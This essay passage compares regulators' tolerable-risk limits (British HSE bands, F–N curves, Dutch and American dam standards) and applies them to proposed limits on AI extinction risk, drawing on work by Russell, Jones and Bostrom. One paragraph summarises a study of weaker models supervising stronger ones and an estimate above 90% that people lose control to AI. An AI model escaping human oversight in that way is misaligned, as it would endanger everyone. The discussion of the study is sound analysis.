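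The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risk into three regions. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators don't usually press for further reductions. Anything in between is tolerable, which is narrower than "acceptable". It means that people put up with the risk to gain a benefit, and expect the operator to control it and reduce it as low as reasonably practicable.

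HSE based both boundaries on risks that people already faced. It first set the upper boundary for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly the existing risk for the most exposed groups in the most dangerous trades. It then divided by ten for the public, and the resulting 1 in 10,000 was close to the average yearly risk of dying on British roads at the time. The lower boundary, 1 in a million a year, is very small compared with the ordinary risks of life. It is also close to the NRC's figures, but this is weak evidence that either regulator chose the right number, because both used everyday risk as their benchmark.

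HSE acknowledged in 2001 that its upper limits seldom decide a case, because hazards that dangerous tend to provoke wider public concern first. Most of the scheme's practical effect comes from the duty to reduce risks that fall within the tolerable region.

The test for that duty comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after an unsupported roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

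Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 100 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.) That is within the tolerable region. A new barrier would cut the risk to 1 in 200,000, and the plant will run for another 20 years. The barrier would prevent, on average,

100 × (1/50,000 − 1/200,000) × 20 = 0.03 deaths.

If the regulator values the prevention of one death at £2 million, the barrier is worth £60,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it at any higher price. Under the British test, the operator must multiply that value by a factor for gross disproportion, which the law does not fix. With a factor of 5, the operator must install the barrier if it costs up to £300,000, but may refuse if it costs £1 million.

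The answer depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate. If the true risk is four times higher, at 1 in 12,500, and the barrier reduces it by the same proportion, the risk reduction is worth £240,000. Five times that is £1.2 million, so the operator should have bought the £1 million barrier. The operator usually makes the first estimate and also pays for the precaution, so it has a reason to underestimate the risk.

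The duty to keep reducing risk is weaker in American practice. The NRC removed the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its safety goals in 1983. During the trial period that followed, it valued safety improvements at $1,000 for each person-rem averted (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed). It applied this test mainly to plants that missed an objective. The trade body equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life saved, so the NRC's rate came to about $10 million per life. That rate is generous, but a plant that met every objective did not have to apply it. The British duty would apply to the same plant until its risk became very low or further precautions became grossly expensive.

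The advantage of bands is that an AI developer whose risk estimate was just under the ceiling would still have to adopt cheap safeguards. The drawback is that the two British boundaries are a factor of 100 apart, and between them the outcome depends on calculations like the one above, whose inputs a developer and a regulator could dispute for months.

### Inferring a limit from what people accept

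Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in 1969 that regulators look at how people already behave. He reasoned that society reaches a rough balance by trial and error between the risks and benefits of each technology, so accident statistics should reveal what people will accept. For activities such as hunting, driving, flying and using electric power, he estimated deaths per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars, and plotted one against the other.

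Starr found that accepted risk rose steeply with benefit, and that people accepted roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from imposed ones with a similar benefit. If skiers accept one death per million hours of skiing, to take a round figure, the matching limit for an imposed hazard is one per billion hours. Someone who lives beside the hazard is exposed for 8,760 hours a year, so would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 114,000, which is within HSE's tolerable region.

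Starr used a more direct comparison for nuclear power. He put the deaths associated with conventional electricity at four a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used that as a criterion for reactors. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee similarly estimated that pollution from coal kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is slightly more than a million-kilowatt station can generate in a year. It proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

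The weak point in basing a limit on the risks people already live with is the assumption that they have accepted those risks. They may not know about them or may have no affordable alternative. Someone who breathes smoke from a coal plant, for example, has not necessarily agreed to it. A limit set this way can permit a level of risk that exists only because of past neglect.

Surveys offer another way to learn what people will accept, as Otway and Cohen noted in *Revealed Preferences* (1975), their comments on Starr's method. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also judged whether each was safe enough and, if not, how many times safer it should be.

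The participants generally considered existing risks too high, which contradicts Starr's starting assumption. Their ratings of current risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit, but they would accept higher levels of risk for more useful activities. As Starr had found, they were stricter about imposed risks. People also object more to dangers they dread, cannot control or do not understand.

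Seventy-six members of one civic group are a poor sample of a country, but when researchers repeated the study with a diverse group of Americans almost 40 years later, the ranking of risks had barely changed, and dread had more influence than before. The order of people's worries seems to be stable, but it doesn't give a regulator a numerical limit. People can also say they want more safety without having to pay for it, and a person who wants flying to be ten times safer might not pay the fare. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed ways to identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk and doubted that they would work.

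The finding that people tolerate less risk when it is imposed on them is still useful, because both behaviour and surveys support it. Sources differ on how much stricter a regulator should be about imposed risk. Starr's data suggest a factor of about 1,000, while HSE allows workers only ten times the risk it allows the public. A disaster caused by a frontier model would mostly kill people who had no say in the training run, and many of them would dread the risk and understand it poorly. On this evidence, the public would expect a limit at the strict end of the range a regulator considered.

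### What the older cases have in common

Each of these methods needs a benefit that regulators can describe and, preferably, measure. The NRC's advisers could compare deaths per kilowatt-hour because reactors and coal plants both produce electricity. HSE's idea of tolerable risk requires a benefit to weigh against the risk, and Starr needed the benefit in dollars for his graph. Before a training run, a developer does not know what the model will be able to do, so it can only guess at what the public would gain.

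The regulators also knew who was in danger. They could draw a circle around a reactor, count the people inside it and estimate the dose each would receive. HSE could distinguish a plant's workers from the people living nearby. The people exposed to an AI catastrophe live everywhere, including in countries that have no part in the decision and may receive little of the benefit.

Finally, the regulators had legal authority to choose a limit. Congress left the meaning of "adequate protection" to a public agency, which published drafts and answered comments. Britain's Parliament wrote the duty to do what is reasonably practicable into law in 1974, and the Sizewell inquiry heard objections in public before HSE set numerical limits. These procedures gave people who disagreed a place to object and an official body to hold responsible, which an AI developer choosing its own limit cannot offer. They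 did not show that 0.1% or 1 in 10,000 was correct.

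## Stricter limits for accidents that kill many people

A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people a hazard could kill at once. Suppose two chemical plants each expose 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. At one plant, small leaks kill a single person about once a century. At the other, the only danger is an explosion that would kill all 1,000 neighbours and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Every neighbour faces the same risk, the average number of deaths is the same, and both plants fall within the British tolerable region. Many regulators still regard the explosion as worse, so they limit societal risk, meaning the probabilities of accidents that kill various numbers of people at once.

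### The F–N curve

The usual tool for setting stricter limits on deadlier accidents came from nuclear engineering. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed judging reactors by a line on a graph of how much radioactive iodine they might release and how often. Larger releases had to be rarer. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), part of a manual for American dam and levee engineers, traces British work on societal risk back to this "Farmer Curve". Later engineers replaced iodine with deaths on the graph so that they could use it for chemical plants and dams too.

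An F–N curve shows the yearly frequency F(N) of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant has three possible accidents: a small fire that kills one person (9 in 10,000 a year), a larger fire that kills ten (9 in 100,000) and an explosion that kills 100 (9 in a million). Then F(100) is 9 in a million. F(10) includes both the larger fire and the explosion, so it is 9.9 in 100,000. F(1) includes all three accidents, so it is 9.99 in 10,000.

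A regulator can require the whole curve to stay below a limit line:

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

Here *C* is the tolerated frequency of accidents that kill anyone, and *a* sets how fast the tolerated frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the line risk neutral if *a* = 1, because accidents that kill ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer. With *a* = 2 they must be a hundred times rarer, and the chapter calls the line risk averse.

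As the engineering consultant Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines*, any single event on a line with a = 1 has the same average toll. Ten deaths once in 10,000 years and 1,000 deaths once in a million years both come to 0.001 deaths a year. But a plant can have accidents of many sizes, and it may use up the allowance at every size. Its average yearly deaths are F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on. With C = 0.001 and accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, that sum can reach

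0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0075,

or seven and a half times the toll of one event on the line. Even a "neutral" line is therefore only a loose control on average deaths.

### The British, Dutch and American limits

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, published a single point instead of a line. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of accidents killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from studies of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. It rests on a political judgement about that one place, because ministers decided, after Parliament had discussed the studies, that the risk there would be just tolerable once improvements were made. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for other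 accidents, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites, also states a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk is purely societal, though operators should take cheap measures voluntarily. The potential for a large accident can still affect what an operator has to spend, because HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes official guidance that the test of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

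The Dutch government chose a much steeper line. Under a decree published in Staatsblad (2004), the official bulletin of Dutch laws, an authority deciding on a hazardous site had to compare the site's risk with three values: 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. These values lie on the line 10^-3/N^2, where N is the number of deaths. For transport routes, Staatsblad (2013) gives values ten times higher with the same slope.

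Both lines were guides rather than binding limits. A background document from NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, calls the value "orienting" and not a hard legal norm. An authority could approve a plant above the line if it gave reasons. According to TU Delft, the authority also had to justify the risk of a plant below the line.

The textbook also shows how the square can arise. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed limiting the country's average yearly deaths plus three times their standard deviation, which measures how far the toll in a given year tends to stray from the average. If an accident kills N people with a small yearly probability p, the standard deviation is about N√p. With 1,000 independent sites it is about N√(1,000p), and the average is small enough to ignore. Setting the national limit at 3 gives

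3 × N√(1,000p) ≤ 3, so p ≤ 10^-3/N^2.

That is the Dutch line for industrial sites. The match depends on the choice of inputs, and multiplying the standard deviation by one instead of three would have made the limit nine times looser. The limit also depends on the number of sites. With 10,000 sites, each could have only a tenth of the allowance.

Dutch authorities no longer have to calculate the curve. The rules of a new Environment Act took effect on 1 January 2024, according to the government gazette, Staatscourant (2025). According to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet written before the change, the new system relies on mapped zones where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could threaten people. Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

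American dam regulators use a = 1. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) set the line at 0.001 lives a year, or 10^-3/N. Risks above the line are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and for risks below it the dam's owner must still consider practicable reductions. FERC judges cases individually when a failure would kill at least 1,000 people but has a probability below 1 in a million a year. It then reviews the project's benefits and risks and looks critically at how much confidence the estimate deserves.

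The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams, revised its guidelines in 2022. The guideline is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for failures that would kill up to ten people. Above that, it falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, reaching 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths, and stays at that level for larger failures. The 1 in 10,000 level is about a ninetieth of the average American's yearly chance of dying from any cause. The bureau considers the exact slope less important than the principle that dams which could kill many people should meet a higher standard.

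The second flat stretch keeps dams with a very low chance of failure from competing for funds with dams far more likely to fail. Australia's committee on large dams flattened its own line for a different reason, at 1 in a million in 1994 and at 1 in 100,000 in 2003. It described these levels as the lowest risks that anyone could realistically assure with existing dams and methods of estimation. Neither body claimed that deaths beyond the first thousand don't matter.

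The table compares the tolerated yearly frequencies for one site. The British row extends the single official point with a = 1.

| | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| British point, extended | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dutch industrial sites, before 2024 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| American dams | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

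For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British and Dutch figures differ by a factor of 10,000, although both countries had experienced regulators overseeing similar chemical plants. Some of the gap arises because the British figure marks where risk becomes intolerable, while the Dutch one was a value for comparison, but the disagreement is still very large.

### From fifty deaths to eight billion

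The British point can be extended to any number of deaths with the formula

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a.

| Deaths | Tolerated yearly frequency, a = 1 | Tolerated yearly frequency, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10^-8 | 5 × 10^-13 |
| 8 billion | about 10^-12 | about 10^-20 |

The total limit in the running example, 1 in 1,000 over ten years, is about 10^-4 a year for a disaster that kills at least a million people. That is 10,000 times looser than the British standard extended with a = 1. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the British figure applies to one site and the total limit applies to all covered runs together. But if 20 developers each counted as a site, their combined limit under the British standard would be 2 × 10^-7 a year, and the total limit would still be 500 times looser.

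A line drawn for local accidents probably means little when extended this far. At 100 deaths, the choice between a = 1 and a = 2 changes the British figure by a factor of two, a difference that no accident record could reveal. At a million deaths it changes the figure by a factor of 20,000, and at eight billion by 160 million. A regulator therefore cannot use experience with ordinary industrial accidents to determine which exponent is right, even though the limit for the largest accidents depends almost entirely on it.

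The results also become hard to compare with anything. A frequency of 10^-12 a year means once in a trillion years, about 70 times the age of the universe. HSE thought F–N curves useful partly because they let people compare industrial accidents with natural disasters. Suppose, as a rough guess, that an asteroid large enough to kill everyone arrives once in 100 million years. That frequency is about 8,000 times the a = 1 figure. A regulator may reasonably be stricter about man-made dangers than natural ones, but an industry that met this limit would add almost nothing to the danger people already face.

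The a = 1 figures mean that accidents of any given size at one site may kill, on average, one person a century. The a = 2 figures have no such simple interpretation, and the far end of the line depends entirely on the exponent. Even the average of one death a century is based on what ministers would accept in return for the benefits of the Canvey Island plants. A technology that benefits billions of people might justify more deaths, just as FERC can tolerate a dam above the line because of its special benefits to society. The extended figures are therefore poor limits for AI, but they do show that a government which chose the running example's limit would accept far more risk than industrial safety standards, applied evenly, would permit.

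### Whether a large accident deserves extra weight

The case for stricter limits starts with the damage a disaster does beyond the deaths. A country can absorb 1,000 deaths spread over a year and many towns. If the same 1,000 people die in one town on one day, the town may lose its doctors and much of its local government, and more people may die as a result. A disaster that killed a million could disrupt food supplies or provoke a war.

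Large accidents also damage trust. The Bureau of Reclamation's manual says that more than 100 people may die on American roads in a day without attracting much attention, while an airliner crash that killed as many would be international news. It adds that legislation usually follows if such events happen more often than society will tolerate. The dam safety committee in New South Wales, Australia, is similarly concerned that the federal government might have to step in after a failure that kills more than 1,000 people.

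Irreversibility matters most for extinction, which would leave no survivors to find out what went wrong and change the rules, and would prevent all later generations from existing. If humanity would otherwise last for another thousand generations of eight billion people, extinction would prevent a thousand times as many lives as it ended. Counting those future people would lower the British figure with a = 1 from about 10^-12 to about 10^-15. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from ever existing harms them, so a regulator would be taking a side whether or not it counted them.

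Most of these are reasons to count more harm, and they don't require a steeper line. If an explosion kills 1,000 people at once and another 500 die because the explosion destroyed the hospital, N is 1,500, and a regulator can apply a = 1 to that total. An exponent of 2 is a crude substitute for this accounting because it multiplies the weight of each death by ten whenever the toll grows tenfold, whether or not the disaster causes any further damage.

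The main argument against aversion to large accidents is that each death is equally bad for the person who dies. Suppose a government can either strengthen a dam or make some roads safer, for the same cost. The dam has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of failing and killing 1,000 people, an average of 0.5 deaths a year. The road scheme would save two lives a year. If the government chooses the dam because of this aversion, it counts road deaths for less than dam deaths, and 1.5 more people die each year on average.

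*Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) proved that aversion to catastrophe can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a job is certain to kill one of two workers and leave the other safe. The employer could instead split the work so that each faces an independent 1 in 2 chance of death. On average one person dies either way. Splitting the work seems fairer, but it creates a 1 in 4 chance that both die and a 1 in 4 chance that neither does. Someone averse to catastrophe would keep the original arrangement because it rules out both workers dying.

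If the workers' independent risks are p and q, both die with probability pq. For a fixed total p + q, this product is largest when the risks are equal, so sharing risk more evenly makes it more likely that both will die. Keeney shows that anyone who values this kind of equity and judges outcomes by the number of deaths must be risk prone, meaning that they prefer a gamble to a certain loss with the same average.

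The employer could avoid this result by tossing a coin to decide who does the dangerous job. Each worker then faces a 1 in 2 chance of death, and they cannot both die. This is fair beforehand, though the number of deaths is the same as under the unfair arrangement. Keeney and Winkler later drew this distinction between fairness in the risks people face and fairness in the deaths that result, in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985). On the model in *Equity in Social Risk* (1988), people may also prefer an unequal distribution of risk if those who bear more of it receive enough benefit in return.

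Keeney's conflict matters little for global disasters. A risk-prone regulator would prefer a 1 in 8 billion chance of extinction to the certain death of one person chosen at random. But both options give everyone alive the same chance of dying, so fairness is no reason to prefer the chance of extinction.

### What people choose in experiments

Regulators often justify steep lines by saying that the public is averse to large accidents. The experimental evidence for this aversion is mixed and covers only small numbers of deaths.

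Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) tested Keeney's argument in a technical note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*. They compared the certain loss of one unidentified life in a group of N people with an independent risk of 1/N for each member, so the average was one death in both cases. Most participants showed aversion to catastrophe, at least for choices of this kind.

However, the catastrophe in this choice is small. In a group of 1,000, independent risks give a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance of one death, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. People who prefer the certain death give up a 37% chance of no deaths, mostly to avoid losing two or three people. Their preference may reflect a dislike of uncertainty about deaths, but it is weak evidence of how people regard an accident that kills hundreds.

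Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, found the opposite. In two experimental tasks, lay people and hazard experts evaluated prospects involving 1 to 100 potential deaths, and neither group was risk averse. Rheinberger also notes that many official guidelines had recommended giving large accidents extra weight without evidence that lay people wanted it. This experiment is the more relevant one for industrial safety because it covers death tolls typical of serious industrial accidents and includes people who work on hazards.

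News coverage is weak evidence of aversion, since people can pay more attention to a plane crash without wanting the government to let more people die on the roads to prevent it. Dread, which depends on the type of danger as well as the number of deaths, may also explain some of the reaction. A government could not claim clear public support for using a = 2. Experiments that stop at 100 deaths also don't show what people would want for accidents that could kill a million people, or everyone.

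### Contradictory verdicts

Limit lines have a further problem, whatever their slope. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. Two small invented plants illustrate how the conclusions can be unreasonable. Plant B's F–N curve appeared earlier, and the limit is the American line for dams, 10^-3/N.

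| Yearly frequency | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that kill 1 person | 12 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 |
| Accidents that kill 10 | none | 9 in 100,000 |
| Accidents that kill 100 | none | 9 in a million |
| Average deaths a year | 0.0012 | 0.0027 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Plant A fails because its F(1) is 12 in 10,000, above the limit of 10 in 10,000. Plant B passes because it stays just below the line at every point, even though it kills more than twice as many people on average and is the only one that can have a large accident. A regulator should prefer A whether or not it is averse to large accidents.

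A third plant, C, shows the inconsistency. Its only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 12 in a million a year. The limit for 100 deaths is 10 in a million, so C also fails. Now suppose a company plans to toss a coin to decide whether to build A or C. Before the toss, the frequency of accidents that kill at least one person is about 6 in 10,000 a year, and the frequency of accidents that kill 100 is 6 in a million. Both are well below the limits. The regulator would approve the plan before the toss but have to reject either plant after it.

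Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule of minimising expected disutility, which means average harm. The regulator first chooses a number, D(N), for how bad an accident with N deaths is. It then multiplies the frequency of each possible accident by its D(N) and adds up the results. If D(N) = N, the total is the average number of deaths, 0.0012 for A and 0.0027 for B. If the regulator is averse to large accidents, it might use D(N) = N^2, which gives 0.0012 for A and about 0.1 for B. Plant A has the lower total both times. The coin toss causes no problem either, because its total is halfway between those of A and C and so cannot be under a ceiling that both plants exceed.

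This method is more demanding than a line because somebody has to choose D(N) and defend it in public, and analysts need a frequency for every size of accident. The rarest outcomes can also dominate the total. One extinction is as bad as 8,000 separate disasters that each kill a million people if D(N) = N, but as bad as 64 million of them if D(N) = N^2. In the second case, the total could depend almost entirely on a guess about extinction.

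The total limit in the running example is a single point, like the British one. It applies to the chance of a million or more deaths, so a disaster that kills 900,000 people does not count toward it and extinction gets no extra weight. If the government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of exactly a million deaths over ten years, giving each death equal weight would allow only a 1 in 8 million chance of extinction over the same period. With D(N) = N^2, it would be 1 in 64 billion. To set a separate limit for extinction, the government would have to choose between figures like these.

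## Choosing a number for AI

Proposed figures for a tolerable risk of extinction from AI range from one in a billion a year to more than 90% for a single gamble. Most of the gap comes from what each author compares AI with. Some use nuclear reactors, others use the income and years of life that AI might bring, and developers tend to look at what their rivals are doing.

### Limits borrowed from reactors

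Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, derived a limit from nuclear reactor safety in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasoned that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a meltdown, the acceptable yearly chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

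This argument is most persuasive as a demand for consistency. If a society requires reactor operators to show that a meltdown is very unlikely, it has no obvious reason to ask less of AI developers whose products might cause far more harm.

The number itself is less well supported. The NRC's benchmark for severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser than Russell's starting point. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports a version of the argument that starts from 1 in a million and still arrives at 1 in 100 million, roughly the risk from an asteroid. Under both versions, extinction is at most a hundred times less tolerable than a meltdown, which is a strangely small factor. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people (an invented figure), extinction would kill 8 million times as many. Dividing the NRC's benchmark by 100 gives a limit of 1 in a million a year,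 and dividing it by 8 million gives 1 in 80 billion.

Russell could reply that his verdict still holds. The interview also quotes company heads' estimates of the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm, 25% from Amodei and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. These are guesses about a total risk, and catastrophic harm is broader than extinction. But even a 10% chance of extinction spread over 50 years would be about 1 in 500 a year, which is 2,000 times the loosest of these limits. Borrowed limits are precise enough to rule out a risk that large. They are much less useful for a run whose risk might be 1 in 10 million, because the answer then depends on which version of the analogy the regulator prefers.

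### Compton's three in a million

The first atomic test seems to offer a closer precedent, because in 1942 some of the physicists involved worried that a bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and destroy the world. Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's work in Chicago, discussed the episode with the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an account in *The American Weekly* in 1959. In her telling, Compton would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

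The historical record confirms that scientists worried about igniting the atmosphere and did the calculations, but it doesn't support the figure of three in a million. In a 1946 report, a year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were larger and concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, but gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of odds. In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled a demand for a firm conclusion that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea, which is a stricter standard than a three-in-a-million chance.

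The figure is a poor precedent for a limit because it rests on one second-hand account written 17 years after the event. The better precedent is that scientists did the calculation before the test and were apparently prepared to stop. They could do the calculation because they knew the mechanism and could measure most of its inputs, whereas nobody has a comparable equation for a frontier model.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in simple games and measured how often supervision failed as the gap in ability grew. They proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI of general human ability ends with people losing control of the Earth. They estimated that this probability is above 90%.

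The name "Compton constant" is misleading because Compton's reported three in a million was a limit, whereas the constant is an estimate of risk that somebody would still have to compare with a limit. It also isn't constant, because the danger depends on the precautions people take. Games between today's models are weak evidence for forecasts about far stronger ones. The proposal is still useful because it would make developers publish a number and their reasoning, which critics could then challenge.

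### Weighing growth against extinction

Risk limits borrowed from other fields don't account for what people might gain from AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) includes these gains in a model of when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth.

The value of being alive is an input to the model. Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and average yearly consumption to be about $40,000. A year of life is then worth roughly six years of consumption, or 6 units on a scale where a 1% rise in income adds about 0.01.

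The value of a large rise in income depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount, 0.69 units. Suppose AI would double everyone's income for good but carries a one-off probability *p* of killing everyone. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × (6 + 0.69) > 6, so p < 0.69/6.69 ≈ 10%.

Many economists think extra money loses its value faster than that. A common alternative sets utility at 7 − 1/c, where c is income relative to today's. Doubling income then adds 0.5 units, so the highest acceptable risk is 0.5/6.5, or 7.7%. With this formula, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite income would add only one unit and justify a risk of at most 1 in 7.

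In Jones's first model, a society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises income by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly risk of extinction. It should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, and its value rises as people grow richer. If the risk is 1% a year, society should stop when that value reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster than logarithmic utility assumes, society stops after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the threshold is 5, which is below today's value, so society should never start. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made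 up", yet the difference of one percentage point between them determines whether society should run the AI at all.

A second model assumes growth of 2% a year without AI and treats extinction as a one-off risk when AI is adopted. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| How fast extra income loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
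|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (7 − 1/c) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, infinite income justifies only half the 1-in-7 risk from the simple calculation, because ordinary growth would eventually have produced much of the gain.

These percentages are far too high to serve as limits, even for someone who accepts the model, because they mark the point at which the gamble stops being worthwhile. A society that accepted a 7.7% risk in exchange for doubled income would be no better off, on average, than one that refused, so a regulator that set its limit there would allow enough risk to cancel the entire benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden extended the model to allow for such pauses, and an August 2025 correction to *The AI Dilemma*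 reports that some pauses are optimal, which faulty code had previously missed.

The value of life is also a weak input. Economists mostly derive it from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not necessarily accept $1 million for a 1 in 10 chance. Jones's model also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter limits.

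Still, anyone who ignores benefits is in effect valuing them at almost nothing. On Jones's figures, a one-off risk of 1 in a billion is worth taking for a permanent rise in income of about 0.025 cents per person per year. A government that sets a limit of 1 in a billion for a useful technology should be able to explain what else it is protecting.

### Longer lives, later generations and unequal gains

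The last column of the table shows that longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than extra income does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the model, extra years don't lose their value as extra income does, so the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as Jones gives the distant future more weight, even for infinite income. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, because every later generation lives longer too.

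That result depends on assuming that the death rate never falls without AI. Suppose instead that 1,000 more generations would live, and that ordinary medicine would double lifespans after four of them. Without AI, humanity would get 4 + 2 × 996 = 1,996 lifetimes of today's length. With successful AI it would get 2,000, because all 1,000 generations would live twice as long. The highest acceptable risk is then 4/2,000, or 1 in 500. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore care much more about human survival than about getting a cure early.

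The tolerable risk also depends on people's incomes and on who benefits from AI. With utility of 7 − 1/c, a person on half the average American income would accept a 17% risk to double it, while a person on twice the average would accept only 3.7%. If AI doubles income for half the population and does nothing for the rest, the average gain justifies a 4% risk, but the half who gain nothing face that risk too.

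### Risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from years of life instead of income. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure disease and ageing. If people now have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

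(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 97%.

With a gain of only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch, because the choice between now and never is artificial. In his model, a person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during each year of waiting. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and another year of safety work would cut it to 15%. Waiting would then raise a person's chance of surviving into the new era from 80% to 0.975 × 85%, or about 83%. If the extra year cut the risk only to 19%, waiting would lower the chance from 80% to 79%. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

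He also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even though the bet would not change their life expectancy. His timetable depends on there being no other cure for ageing. He thinks a delay of around 50 years might make sense if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years.

The larger dispute is over whose lives to count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that other important factors would affect the best date overall. One commenter there thought such assumptions should not guide society's decisions. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, caring little about people in future millennia or in other countries.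 That describes politics fairly, but it doesn't justify ignoring those people in a decision that could kill people abroad and prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom's argument shows that refusing AI would also lose lives, which a regulator should count, but not that a risk of 97%, or even 33%, is tolerable.

### Using competitors as the baseline

Developers accept risk for a different reason, because they expect somebody else to create it anyway. They therefore judge a model by its marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond models that competitors already offer or soon will) rather than its absolute risk (all the risk it poses).

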